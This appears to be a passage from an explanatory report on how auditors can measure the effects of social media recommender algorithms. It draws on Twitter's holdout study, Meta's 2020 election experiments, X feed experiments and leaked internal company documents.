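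Even with some randomness, the weights can become very large. If the old rule showed an item once in 10,000 visits and the new rule would always show it, a single record counts 10,000 times, and the estimate depends on what one person happened to do. The problem is worse in real feeds, because ten posts can be chosen from 1,700 candidates and ordered in about 2 × 10³² ways. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) therefore finds the "direct method" attractive for large recommenders. This method uses a model to predict how users would react to each item. The estimates are steadier, but the auditor has to trust the model's predictions for items that few people have seen.

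An operator can make its logs more useful by deliberately adding randomness to its ranking. For example, if X turned on its option to add noise to the ranking weights, an auditor who had the logs and knew the distribution of the noise could work out how likely each feed had been. No weighting of the old logs can recover slow changes, though. If a new rule led people to write different posts after six months, those posts would not be in the old logs.

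### Twitter's holdout group

In 2016, Twitter began using machine learning to rank its home timeline. To have a baseline for improving its algorithm, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed tweets and retweets from followed accounts, newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) later used this group to study whose politics the ranking favoured, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. PNAS published the study in early 2022.

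The control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The treatment group was a random 4% of accounts with the ranked timeline. By the rule of thumb above, an audit with groups of two million can detect a change of 0.04 percentage points from a base of 2%, far smaller than any outside audit could detect.

The study counted a tweet as seen once at least half of it had been visible for half a second. The researchers had no say in this definition, because Twitter had built it into its apps. For a set of tweets, they counted the users in each group who saw at least one of them on a given day, and defined amplification as:

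amplification = [(treatment users reached + 1) / (4 × control users reached + 4) − 1] × 100%

The 4 adjusts for the larger treatment group, and the added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero. If a party's tweets reached 8,000 people in the treatment group and 1,000 in the control group, the amplification would be about 100%, meaning a user with the ranked timeline was twice as likely to see them.

Huszár's team applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference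 was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to common belief.

The finding that Twitter amplified the right is about parties as groups. Amplification of individual politicians ranged from below zero to 400%, and the researchers found no significant link between it and party. Both results can hold because the party measure counts each user once, however many of the party's politicians that user sees. Imagine two parties with two politicians each, and suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience, from 100 users in the chronological group to 200 in a ranked group of the same size. In the first party, the two politicians never share any viewers, so the party's reach goes from 200 to 400. In the second, they share no viewers in the chronological feed but all of them in the ranked one, so the party's reach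 stays at 200. Every politician has 100% amplification, but the first party also has 100% and the second has none.

The news results depended on how sources were rated for political bias. An auditor has to make that choice even with access to every log on the platform. The team analysed about 100 million tweets with links to news articles, using bias ratings from two companies. With one company's ratings, partisan sources got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got slightly more than the left. With the other's, the main difference was that the furthest-left group got relatively little.

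### What the Twitter study could not explain

Huszár and his colleagues said they did not know the mechanism. The ranking model may have favoured some feature of right-wing tweets, or right-wing parties may have been better at writing tweets that people respond to. The ranked timeline also added tweets from outside the user's network, such as those that a followed account had liked, so the comparison measures the combined effect of reordering and adding tweets. To separate the two, an auditor would need further tests that switched off one at a time.

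People in the control group saw what people in the treatment group chose to retweet, so the ranking influenced the chronological timelines too. The researchers expected this to shrink the differences between the groups and thought their figures probably understated the true effects. The treatment had also changed since 2016, partly because Twitter used those differences to improve the ranking.

Outsiders later adopted the measure, but without access to the control group. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* used a browser extension to compare the tweets on volunteers' screens with everything their friends had published. The control group had scrolled through a chronological timeline, so amplification figures from the two methods are not interchangeable. However, outsiders can ask users about things that logs don't record. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification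 of divisive content on social media* drew on readers' ratings of tweets and found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified tweets expressing anger by 0.47 standard deviations relative to a chronological baseline.

Twitter's study was not strictly an external audit, because Twitter employed most of the researchers and paid another as a consultant. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance but did not publish them, and the company's policy, investor relations, intellectual property and communications teams had to approve the paper. According to the paper, none of these teams asked for changes at that stage, and the researchers had earlier improved the work on colleagues' advice by adding countries and a second set of bias ratings. Other researchers can request aggregated data to reproduce the main figures, but they can't check the aggregates against the raw logs. AlgorithmWatch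 said in 2022 that companies often carry out the best audits, but that few are credible enough for anyone to take the results seriously.

### Putting the operator's tests to public use

Shortly before Twitter released its study, experts at the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that advises its member governments, proposed making this kind of work routine. Their 2021 report chiefly argues that companies' internal methods are "far superior" to anything available to outsiders. An operator can change the recommender while holding content moderation constant, and can draw on its whole user base. Political recruiters active on the platform don't bias the comparison, since they can reach both groups of users in the experiment equally.

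The report's further claim that no outside method properly tests what recommenders cause was a little too strong. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) accept in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that bots can test how a user's behaviour changes the recommendations. The browser extension on X has since altered real people's feeds without the company's help, although it could not change how X's own system works.

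The group proposed a "fact-finding study" of whether a recommender affects users' relationship with terrorist and violent extremist content. The company would add measurements to A/B tests it was running anyway, or researchers would analyse the logs of old tests, so users would notice nothing. In the design phase, outside researchers and company engineers would agree on the question, method and form of publication, and company lawyers would check the plan for risks to privacy and trade secrets. The researchers would then register the hypothesis publicly. During the study, an outside researcher would work inside the engineering team under a non-disclosure agreement and could vouch that the company had done what the paper described. Afterwards, both sides would publish the results as a scientific paper.

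Extremist content is so rare that even a large platform may struggle to measure the effect. If one user in 10,000 watches it, detecting a 10% rise takes about 16 million users per group. Knott and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring "pathway" behaviour, such as watching borderline material that the platform demotes but does not delete. Far more people do this, but most of them may never move on to extremist content. To address this, the group proposes using old logs to build a statistical model of how well such behaviour predicts later contact with terrorist content. The idea is sensible, but it depends on how much data the platform has kept, and the same model could be used to monitor individual users.

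New Zealand's government arranged talks with Twitter, which informally offered to run the study using the method of Huszár's team. Twitter wanted to combine it with a trial of privacy-preserving software, and that discussion stalled. A broader partnership on such software followed in September 2022, but Elon Musk bought Twitter just as the group's second report was going to press. A working group at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body founded by technology companies, also discussed the proposal. Its members worried about showing private data to outside researchers, and about whether companies' testing software could measure anything besides product improvements. No company engineers were present to answer the second question.

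### Objections to relying on company-run tests

A company tests the versions it might want to launch. If they all maximise watch time in slightly different ways, comparing them will not show what a feed built on a different principle would do. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *How the DSA can enable a public science*, add that companies whose revenue comes mainly from advertising have little reason to test for harm, or to publish the results if they do. Knott and colleagues want approved researchers to be able to run their own A/B tests. Each test would run first on a simulated platform, if one exists, then on company staff and only then on users, after an ethics review.

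A company can also report selectively by running many tests and publishing only the flattering ones. Chance results add to the problem, since a company that checks 100 unrelated measures of a harmless change should expect about five false alarms. Public registration helps with studies that outsiders have joined, but not with tests they never hear about. Lawfare's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* proposes that large platforms disclose the results of the A/B tests they already run. Tech Policy Press' *How to assess platform impact on mental health and civic norms* proposes that they measure outcomes such as mental health alongside growth, with outside review.

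Consent is the hardest of these problems. Twitter did not ask its control group for additional consent, on the grounds that it had created the group for business purposes. In 2022, Knott and Pedreschi's team argued that internal tests have the advantage of avoiding volunteer bias, because all users have already agreed to the terms of service. By 2024 they considered explicit consent vital for tests that researchers initiate. That is probably right, but it reintroduces volunteer bias. Random assignment would still make the comparison fair among those who agreed to take part, but the result might not hold for everyone else.

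The group also regards contact between users in different test groups as a fairly minor problem. That may be true for what one person sees in a week, but it is less convincing for polarisation. Polarisation is a property of whole communities, as the group acknowledges in its 2021 report, and members of one community can end up in different test groups.

The regulation on researchers' data access lists the results of A/B tests among its examples of what researchers can request, but it doesn't list new tests that they design themselves. Auditors may have more freedom, because Knott and colleagues note that the EU's separate rules on independent audits include "experiments" in the definition of the tests an auditor can carry out.

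## Measuring net impact on people and society

An A/B test can show that a new ranking rule brings self-harm videos to more users. Finding out whether a recommender leaves people better or worse off overall takes much more. An auditor who wants to know this has to estimate the recommender's net impact. This is the difference between how things turn out in the world with the recommender and how they would turn out in a world with a stated alternative, counting everyone affected. For a single outcome, such as voting:

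net impact = Σ (outcome with the recommender − outcome under the alternative)

Net impact is the sum of the recommender's effects on everyone, including people who have never opened the app but talk to people who have.

### Compared with what?

Suppose a false rumour about an election spreads through a town of 1,000 people. The table gives invented figures for how many would end up believing it.

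| Version of the world | Believers | Net impact of the recommender compared with this version |
|---|---|---|
| Platform with its recommender | 100 | – |
| Platform with a chronological feed | 120 | 20 fewer believers |
| Platform with a ranking rule that demotes unreliable sources | 60 | 40 more believers |
| No platform | 80 | 20 more believers |

All three answers are correct. An operator can therefore choose the chronological feed as the comparison and truthfully say that its recommender protects people from misinformation, while a critic who compares the recommender with the other ranking rule can truthfully say the opposite.

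"No platform" is the vaguest of the alternatives because people would do something else with the time. The result could be quite different if they read newspapers than if they moved to another app with a similar recommender. It also matters whether the platform disappears for one person or for everybody, since newspapers and politicians would change what they do only if it disappeared for everybody.

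### What Meta let academics test in 2020

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics test several of these alternatives on real users around the US presidential election of November 2020. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the group of 17 academics. Meta paid the costs and its researchers worked on the studies, but it could not block publication. Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds, and the team combined surveys with the platform's records of what people saw and did.

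For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the normal ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the time they saved went to TikTok and YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%.

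After three months of this, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were, what they knew about the election or whether they voted. The polarization measures included affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters.

Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Iyer reports that the team invited 14.6 million users and that 193,880 (1.3%) consented. People without reshares saw less political news and less from untrustworthy sources. They may also have known less about current events, though this appeared only in the unweighted results and not in the estimates weighted to represent Facebook's users. Polarization did not change detectably. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user, and the group without reshares spent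 64% more.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the theory that feeds polarize people by showing them mostly content from their own side. They studied 23,377 users. For half of them, they demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and the other half served as a control group. A pre-test had shown how strong the demotion could be before some people's feeds were nearly empty. The share of like-minded content fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, but less than half of what replaced it came from the other side, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning. People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

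The same paper has figures for every active adult Facebook user in the United States, which no outsider could have produced. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources, but only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of it that way. Echo chambers in the strict sense were therefore uncommon, though they still included tens of millions of people.

### Taking people off the platform

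The Meta project also tested the effect of having no platform, at least for individuals. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They paid the others $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups had some experience of leaving.

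Facebook users who left spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram, eight on other social apps and one on news apps. These roughly 11 minutes equaled about a quarter of the time that the control group spent in the Facebook app. Those who left took less part in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They also scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news, while the gap between people with and without a college degree in the control groups was 0.54. The effects on polarization and turnout were close to zero.

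The result for votes is harder to interpret. The study scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026, equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the effect narrowly missed the team's preregistered significance threshold. An effect of that size could decide a close election, so "no significant effect" is a poor summary. Similarly, the estimated drop in affective polarization, 0.031 standard deviations, was not significant, but it equals about a year and a half of the growth in American polarization since 1978.

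*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment from the same six weeks before the election. It replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, mostly from their own side, and the most common purpose of the presidential ads was fundraising. Removing the political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or participation. The journal version was published in March 2026.

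Most of these outcomes lie outside the platform, so Meta's logs do not contain them. The team asked people about their attitudes and took turnout from state voting records, both of which outsiders can also do. Privileged access helped in other ways, because Meta could invite 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, change or switch off their feeds, and measure who had stayed away. An earlier deactivation experiment, run before the 2018 midterms with 2,897 people recruited through ads, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations, while the 2020 study ruled out effects larger than 0.04. The results may differ because the 2020 campaign exposed people to so much politics whether they used Facebook or not, or because the surveys asked about different issues.

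### A control group that changed halfway

During the chronological feed experiment, Meta changed one of the two feeds being compared. Around the election, the company introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory content. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the paper on the experiment had not reported these measures. They argued that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

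Only some of the measures have been described publicly. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, using a leaked memo written for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they were hate speech or incitement. Others demoted publishers with low quality scores, or posts with keywords that matched claims of voter fraud. Meta switched off the keyword measure on 30 November and some of the others in early December, then brought them back after the attack on 6 January. So the control group's feed probably changed at least twice during the experiment.

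Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta on views of links to over a thousand news sources. From election day, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess's team had found that content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed. Bagchi's team concluded that the emergency measures could explain a considerable part of that gap.

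By a rough calculation, the measures explain between a fifth and a half of the gap, and the ranked feed would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed in normal times. This assumes that the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% and had no effect on the chronological feed. If Meta had kept them on for the whole experiment, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 78% of the chronological feed's, a gap of 22%. If they started on election day, 40 days into the 91-day experiment, and stayed on until the end, the gap without them would have been about 32%. But the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the measures may have done more than the 24% suggests if false stories surged at the same time.

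Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. They had also warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, which correctly compared the two feeds that people had at the time. It is a weaker defence of general claims about what Facebook's algorithm does, because the ranked feed in the study was partly an emergency version.

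The dispute probably affects the other experiments less. Nyhan's team gave both groups a ranked feed, so the measures presumably applied to both and mostly cancelled out. An auditor with the dates of all 63 measures could estimate the effect of the chronological feed separately for each period. Meta gave the congressional committee a full list with dates, which is still not public. Some of the people who worked on the study were Meta employees, so an auditor with inside access should not assume that the operator's staff will mention such measures unprompted. A complete record of changes to the system during the experiment is worth asking for at the start.

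### Do the results still hold?

Even a flawless experiment from 2020 can only measure the effects of Facebook as it was then. The title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates that the feed has since changed in a way that matters for politics. Munger (2024), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, calls the project the pinnacle of social science on social media, but argues that such precise estimates do not provide broadly applicable knowledge of how platforms affect society. The studies come from one country during one unusual election, and the platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat them.

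Munger also objects that the papers use "echo chamber" in different senses, and that the deactivation experiment was too small to show whether it changed votes by enough to matter in a close race. A bigger sample could detect a smaller effect on votes, but it wouldn't keep the results from going out of date. Munger therefore wants the law to make platforms work out and disclose their own effects. The project reportedly cost Meta $20–25 million, or about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue, so Meta could afford to repeat it every few years. If results go out of date this quickly, a standing right to rerun a modest experiment may be more useful to auditors than one very large study.

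### Switching the algorithm on

The participants in Meta's experiments had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Removing the ranking for three months tests the effect of losing it, which may differ from the effect of never having had it. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture the effects of years of earlier use, although they found no sign that the results differed between new and long-standing users.

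Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching users both to and from X's ranked "For You" feed, without any help from X. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between that feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they were using, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

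Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The ranked feed did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. For people who started on the ranked feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, much as in Meta's experiment.

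The likely reason is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some people began following those accounts. At the end of the experiment, the team compared participants' chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one. Someone who switches the ranking off still follows the accounts it led them to.

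Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users. They were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. Correcting for these differences did not change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently in ways that no survey question captured. Still, the experiment makes it hard to read Meta's null results as evidence that ranked feeds have no political effects, because Meta's studies tested only what happens when the recommender is switched off, not what would have happened if it had never been switched on.

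An operator could properly test the effects of long exposure, as an outsider can't, by giving a random group of new accounts a chronological feed from their first day and leaving them on it for years. The holdout group that Twitter kept on its old timeline from 2016 came close, but Huszár and colleagues used it to measure which tweets people saw, not what they believed. Surveying both groups as well would have provided valuable evidence on long exposure.

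### How much outsiders can do alone

The other major experiment of this kind used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users in 2024. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the study, which *Science* published in 2025. The researchers used a language model to flag political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or social distrust. About a tenth of all content in the participants' feeds met this threshold.

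After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed participants' feeds for a week. It pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each experiment had its own control group. People who saw fewer such posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The team calculates that each shift equals at least three years of the usual change in American attitudes. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the end of the study. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasts.

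This result doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's, because the experiments changed different things. In the experiment by Nyhan's team, demoting like-minded sources reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. The extension cut exposure to the flagged posts by 91%. Plausibly, hostile posts polarize people, while agreeable posts from their own side mostly don't.

Both experiments on X measured effects on attitudes without privileged access, so auditors don't always need the operator's help to do this. But working without X's help limited both studies. Gauthier's team had to rely on most participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had. Piccardi and colleagues could run their extension only in desktop browsers and could not draw on X's full stock of posts. To show some participants more hostile content, they had to take posts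 from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by only 23%.

Small samples are another limitation. The standard error of Gauthier's index of attitudes was about 0.043, so the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations (2.8 times the standard error) or larger. The effect it found was almost exactly that size, and effects that are only just detectable tend to be overestimated. Nyhan's team could detect a change of 0.019 in affective polarization, about a sixth as large.

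In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. An operator would want to know whether the effect is real before changing its ranking, and could easily find out from its own tests. *It's the algorithm*, a field study of measures against misinformation, concludes that studies designed jointly with platforms are vital for understanding how their algorithms affect society. That seems right for questions about small effects or about rules that only the operator can build, but the X experiments show that it would be a mistake to wait for such studies.

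### When users influence one another

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users. Their results can differ from the net impact of changing everyone's feed because users influence one another, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose that a new ranking rule raises a user's chance of voting by d if that user gets it, and by a further s if all of the user's friends get it. If only half of the friends get it, the further rise is s/2. In an A/B test that covers the whole platform and splits it equally, users in both groups have on average half of their friends on the new rule. The friends' influence therefore cancels out:

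test result = (d + s/2) − s/2 = d

effect of giving everyone the new rule = d + s

A test can miss much more of an effect than it finds. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, in an experiment with 61 million people, Facebook showed users a message encouraging them to vote. According to *Social influence and political mobilization*, by some of the same researchers, the message led about 60,000 people who saw it to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of its effect on their friends. The researchers found this indirect effect by also comparing the friends of people who got the message with the friends of people who did not, and by checking about 6 million users against voter records. The effect spread only between close friends who often interacted on Facebook. Comparing only people with and without the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the total effect.

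Meta's experiment with chronological feeds had the same weakness. Iyer notes that participants still saw posts from friends who used the ranked feed, so the algorithm indirectly shaped what they read. This could easily hide an effect, particularly on polarization.

Privileged access helps a lot here. An operator knows who is friends with whom, so it can assign whole communities to one version and limit contact between the groups. The drawback is that members of a community resemble one another, and each additional member adds less information. The number of users needed rises by a factor of

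1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each community and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With communities of 1,000 and ρ of just 0.01, a test needs about 11 times as many users. The test from the previous section that needed 313,600 users per group would then need about 3.4 million. A large platform has that many, but no outside panel does.

### When creators adapt

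People who post also respond to the ranking. If a platform starts to reward replies, authors learn to write posts that provoke them. X's new rule against posts written just to get replies suggests that this has happened there. A test on 1% of viewers barely changes an author's audience, so authors keep writing as before, and the test measures the new ranking on posts written for the old one. The feed could look fine during the test and then get worse over the year after launch.

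The 2024 deactivation study has a similar caveat. It measured what happens when individuals leave Facebook, and Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook altogether could also change what news outlets cover. This might reverse the sign of a result. If people who leave know less about the news because outlets publish so much of it on Facebook, then without Facebook the outlets would presumably try to reach them some other way.

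Inside access only partly helps auditors measure how ranking changes affect what people post. With the operator's records of past launches and an archive of posts, an auditor could check whether authors changed their habits soon after a ranking change. If the operator introduced the change in some countries before others, the later countries would provide a comparison. This is weaker evidence than a randomized test, because elections and news events also change what people write. For stronger evidence, an operator could launch a rule in randomly chosen regions and keep it there for a year, but the rule would still reach only part of the audience of authors with international followings.

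### Weighing benefits against harms

An auditor who knew every effect exactly would still have to combine them to measure net impact. In the deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook were a little happier and less anxious and depressed. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) estimates the improvement at 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study during the 2022 French presidential election, likewise found that leaving Facebook improved well-being but reduced political knowledge. Pooling its result with earlier ones, it estimates the improvement in well-being at 0.05 standard deviations.

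So for its American users in 2020, Facebook came with 0.098 more news knowledge and 0.060 less emotional well-being. If an auditor gives the two equal weight, Facebook comes out ahead:

0.098 − 0.060 = 0.038

If well-being counts twice as much as news knowledge, Facebook comes out behind:

0.098 − 2 × 0.060 = −0.022

The total also depends on which outcomes are included. People who left Facebook got better at telling true stories from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations, although this was not statistically significant. Including that result at equal weight lowers the first total from 0.038 to −0.004. The calculation still leaves out everything else that people value about Facebook, such as keeping in touch with relatives. Standard deviations of different outcomes also don't really measure the same good, so these totals are mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on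 the weights.

Choosing the weights for a measure of net impact is a value judgment, so even full access can't settle which weights are right. An auditor can only state the weights openly and show how the result changes with different ones.

Inside access makes it easier to see which users are harmed. Iyer reports that for women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, almost three times the average for all users. A study with a few hundred participants would have had little chance of detecting that. Someone who gives more weight to harm to young people would judge Instagram more severely than the average effect would warrant, even if they agreed with everyone else about what happened.

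## Development records and the operator's constraints

Even if everyone agreed on how to weigh a recommender's benefits against its harms, finding that the harms were greater would not prove that the operator had acted badly. The company may not have known about the harm, or may have had no better system to launch. To find out, an auditor needs the development records, the internal documents on how the company designed, tested and changed the system.

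### What the records contain

Suppose an engineer at a video platform wants to change the ranking. The engineer writes a proposal that states an aim, such as more watch time, and runs an A/B test. Managers then review the results and decide whether to release the change, alter it or drop it. If they release it, a change log records the date and which users get it. If it later causes problems, someone files a fault report with a priority. A large operator runs many such tests at once, so after a few years its files describe many versions that it built and tested but never launched. In a few documents, senior managers change the objective that every team works towards, which affects all the other documents.

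An auditor can learn what the system does from the code and what users saw from the logs. Neither shows what the company knew when it made a decision, or what it could have done instead. For example, the live code doesn't include a version that managers dropped after a test. The engineers may remember it, but people forget and change jobs, so interviews can't replace a document written at the time.

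Not every audit needs these records. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that someone looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, while rigorous inquiries could require access to design decisions. Audits under the Digital Services Act fall between the two. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) says that the firms conducting them use methods from financial auditing, which check that a company's controls exist and work when examined. An auditor could confirm that a platform has a filter for self-harm videos today without learning that the company could have launched it three years earlier.

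### The file on hidden like counts

Most internal documents that have become public are fragments, but one leak contained a nearly complete record of a product launch. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and journalists. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard working paper, uses them to reconstruct Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. Daisy did not change the recommender, but a company would presumably keep the same kinds of documents for a ranking change.

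Daisy's stated aim was to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes their posts got. Internal documents give a second aim, which was to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation. In tests on Instagram, likes became less important to users, and testers reported benefits for themselves and others, though they found it harder to spot popular posts. Revenue fell by 1.0% (±0.9 percentage points), and ad clicks fell by 0.9%. On Facebook, where the company tested Daisy only in Australia, revenue fell by an estimated 0.23% (±2.29 points). The true effect could have been anything from a 2.5% loss to a 2.1% gain, so the test could not show whether hiding likes reduced Facebook's revenue.

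The internal research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram but not on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes. The researchers called the Instagram launch "a judgment call" because their findings did not strongly support it. The launch was planned for 3 March 2020. In a later document, the company considered either launching Daisy with more research and some adjustments or blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram launched it in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that was off by default. The company's public explanation was that hidden like counts helped some people and annoyed others.

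An outsider could have read that explanation and noticed the delay. Only someone with the file could know roughly what hiding the counts had cost in tests, or that revenue was a possible ground for blocking the launch. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* concludes that the company put its commercial interests first. Those interests probably played a part, but the public explanation also fits the test results, since users did miss the counts. The launch was also planned for the month when the pandemic shut down much of the world. An auditor would want the documents from those 14 months, above all the minutes of the meeting where the company chose the opt-in version.

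### What a company knew, and when

In October 2024, attorneys general from 14 US jurisdictions sued TikTok, alleging that it had designed the app to addict young people. They blacked out TikTok's internal material in their complaints, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text in Kentucky's complaint by copying and pasting it. About 30 pages became public before a judge sealed the complaint. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reviewed those pages for the American broadcaster NPR in *States probed TikTok for years*.

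Several passages relate to the Journal's 2021 depression experiment. In a 2020 safety presentation, employees warned that the app "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously". TikTok also ran its own test accounts. One employee followed several accounts like "painhub" and "sadnotes" and reached a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes. Another document put the usual time at 30 minutes in one sitting, close to the 36 minutes that the Journal's bot needed. At least some employees had therefore raised the problem before the newspaper found it, which the Journal could not have learned by running more bots.

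The same pages describe a test of a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Outsiders with enough volunteers might have measured the small effect, but they could not have discovered what the company wanted the tool to achieve.

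An internal TikTok report described the volume of "not attractive subjects" in the main feed as a problem, and Kentucky's investigators found that TikTok then changed the algorithm to show fewer of them. A sock-puppet audit might have detected a preference for attractive faces, but a model trained on users' clicks could equally have produced it, whereas the documents, if the investigators read them correctly, show that the preference was deliberate.

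TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to its safety features, including the default screen-time limits.

A change of objective can matter more than any single feature. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which in practice meant giving more weight to comments, reshares and similar responses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from Haugen's documents, that the company's own researchers had later warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook removed it for civic and health topics. According to an internal note, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced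 meaningful interactions.

Facebook answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. This is true, but its researchers had made a narrower accusation. Zuckerberg's condition is more useful to an auditor because it implies a trade-off that the company could measure. To check this trade-off, the auditor would need to know how much the fix reduced interactions, how much misinformation it prevented, and how large a reduction in interactions counted as material.

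### Four kinds of constraint

When operators explain why they did not fix a problem, they usually cite a constraint. The table gives an invented claim for each kind of constraint, with the records that could test it.

| Kind of constraint | Example of a claim | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Our software can't recognise depressing videos reliably | Its measured error rates, and whether the company already uses it for something else, such as placing ads |
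| Commercial | A safer feed would drive users away | Every test of a safer feed, with its effect on retention and revenue |
| Legal | Privacy law forbids us to keep the necessary data | The legal advice, its date, and what the company does in countries with different laws |
| Organizational | No team has the staff | Rejected requests for staff, and the projects that got people in the same months |

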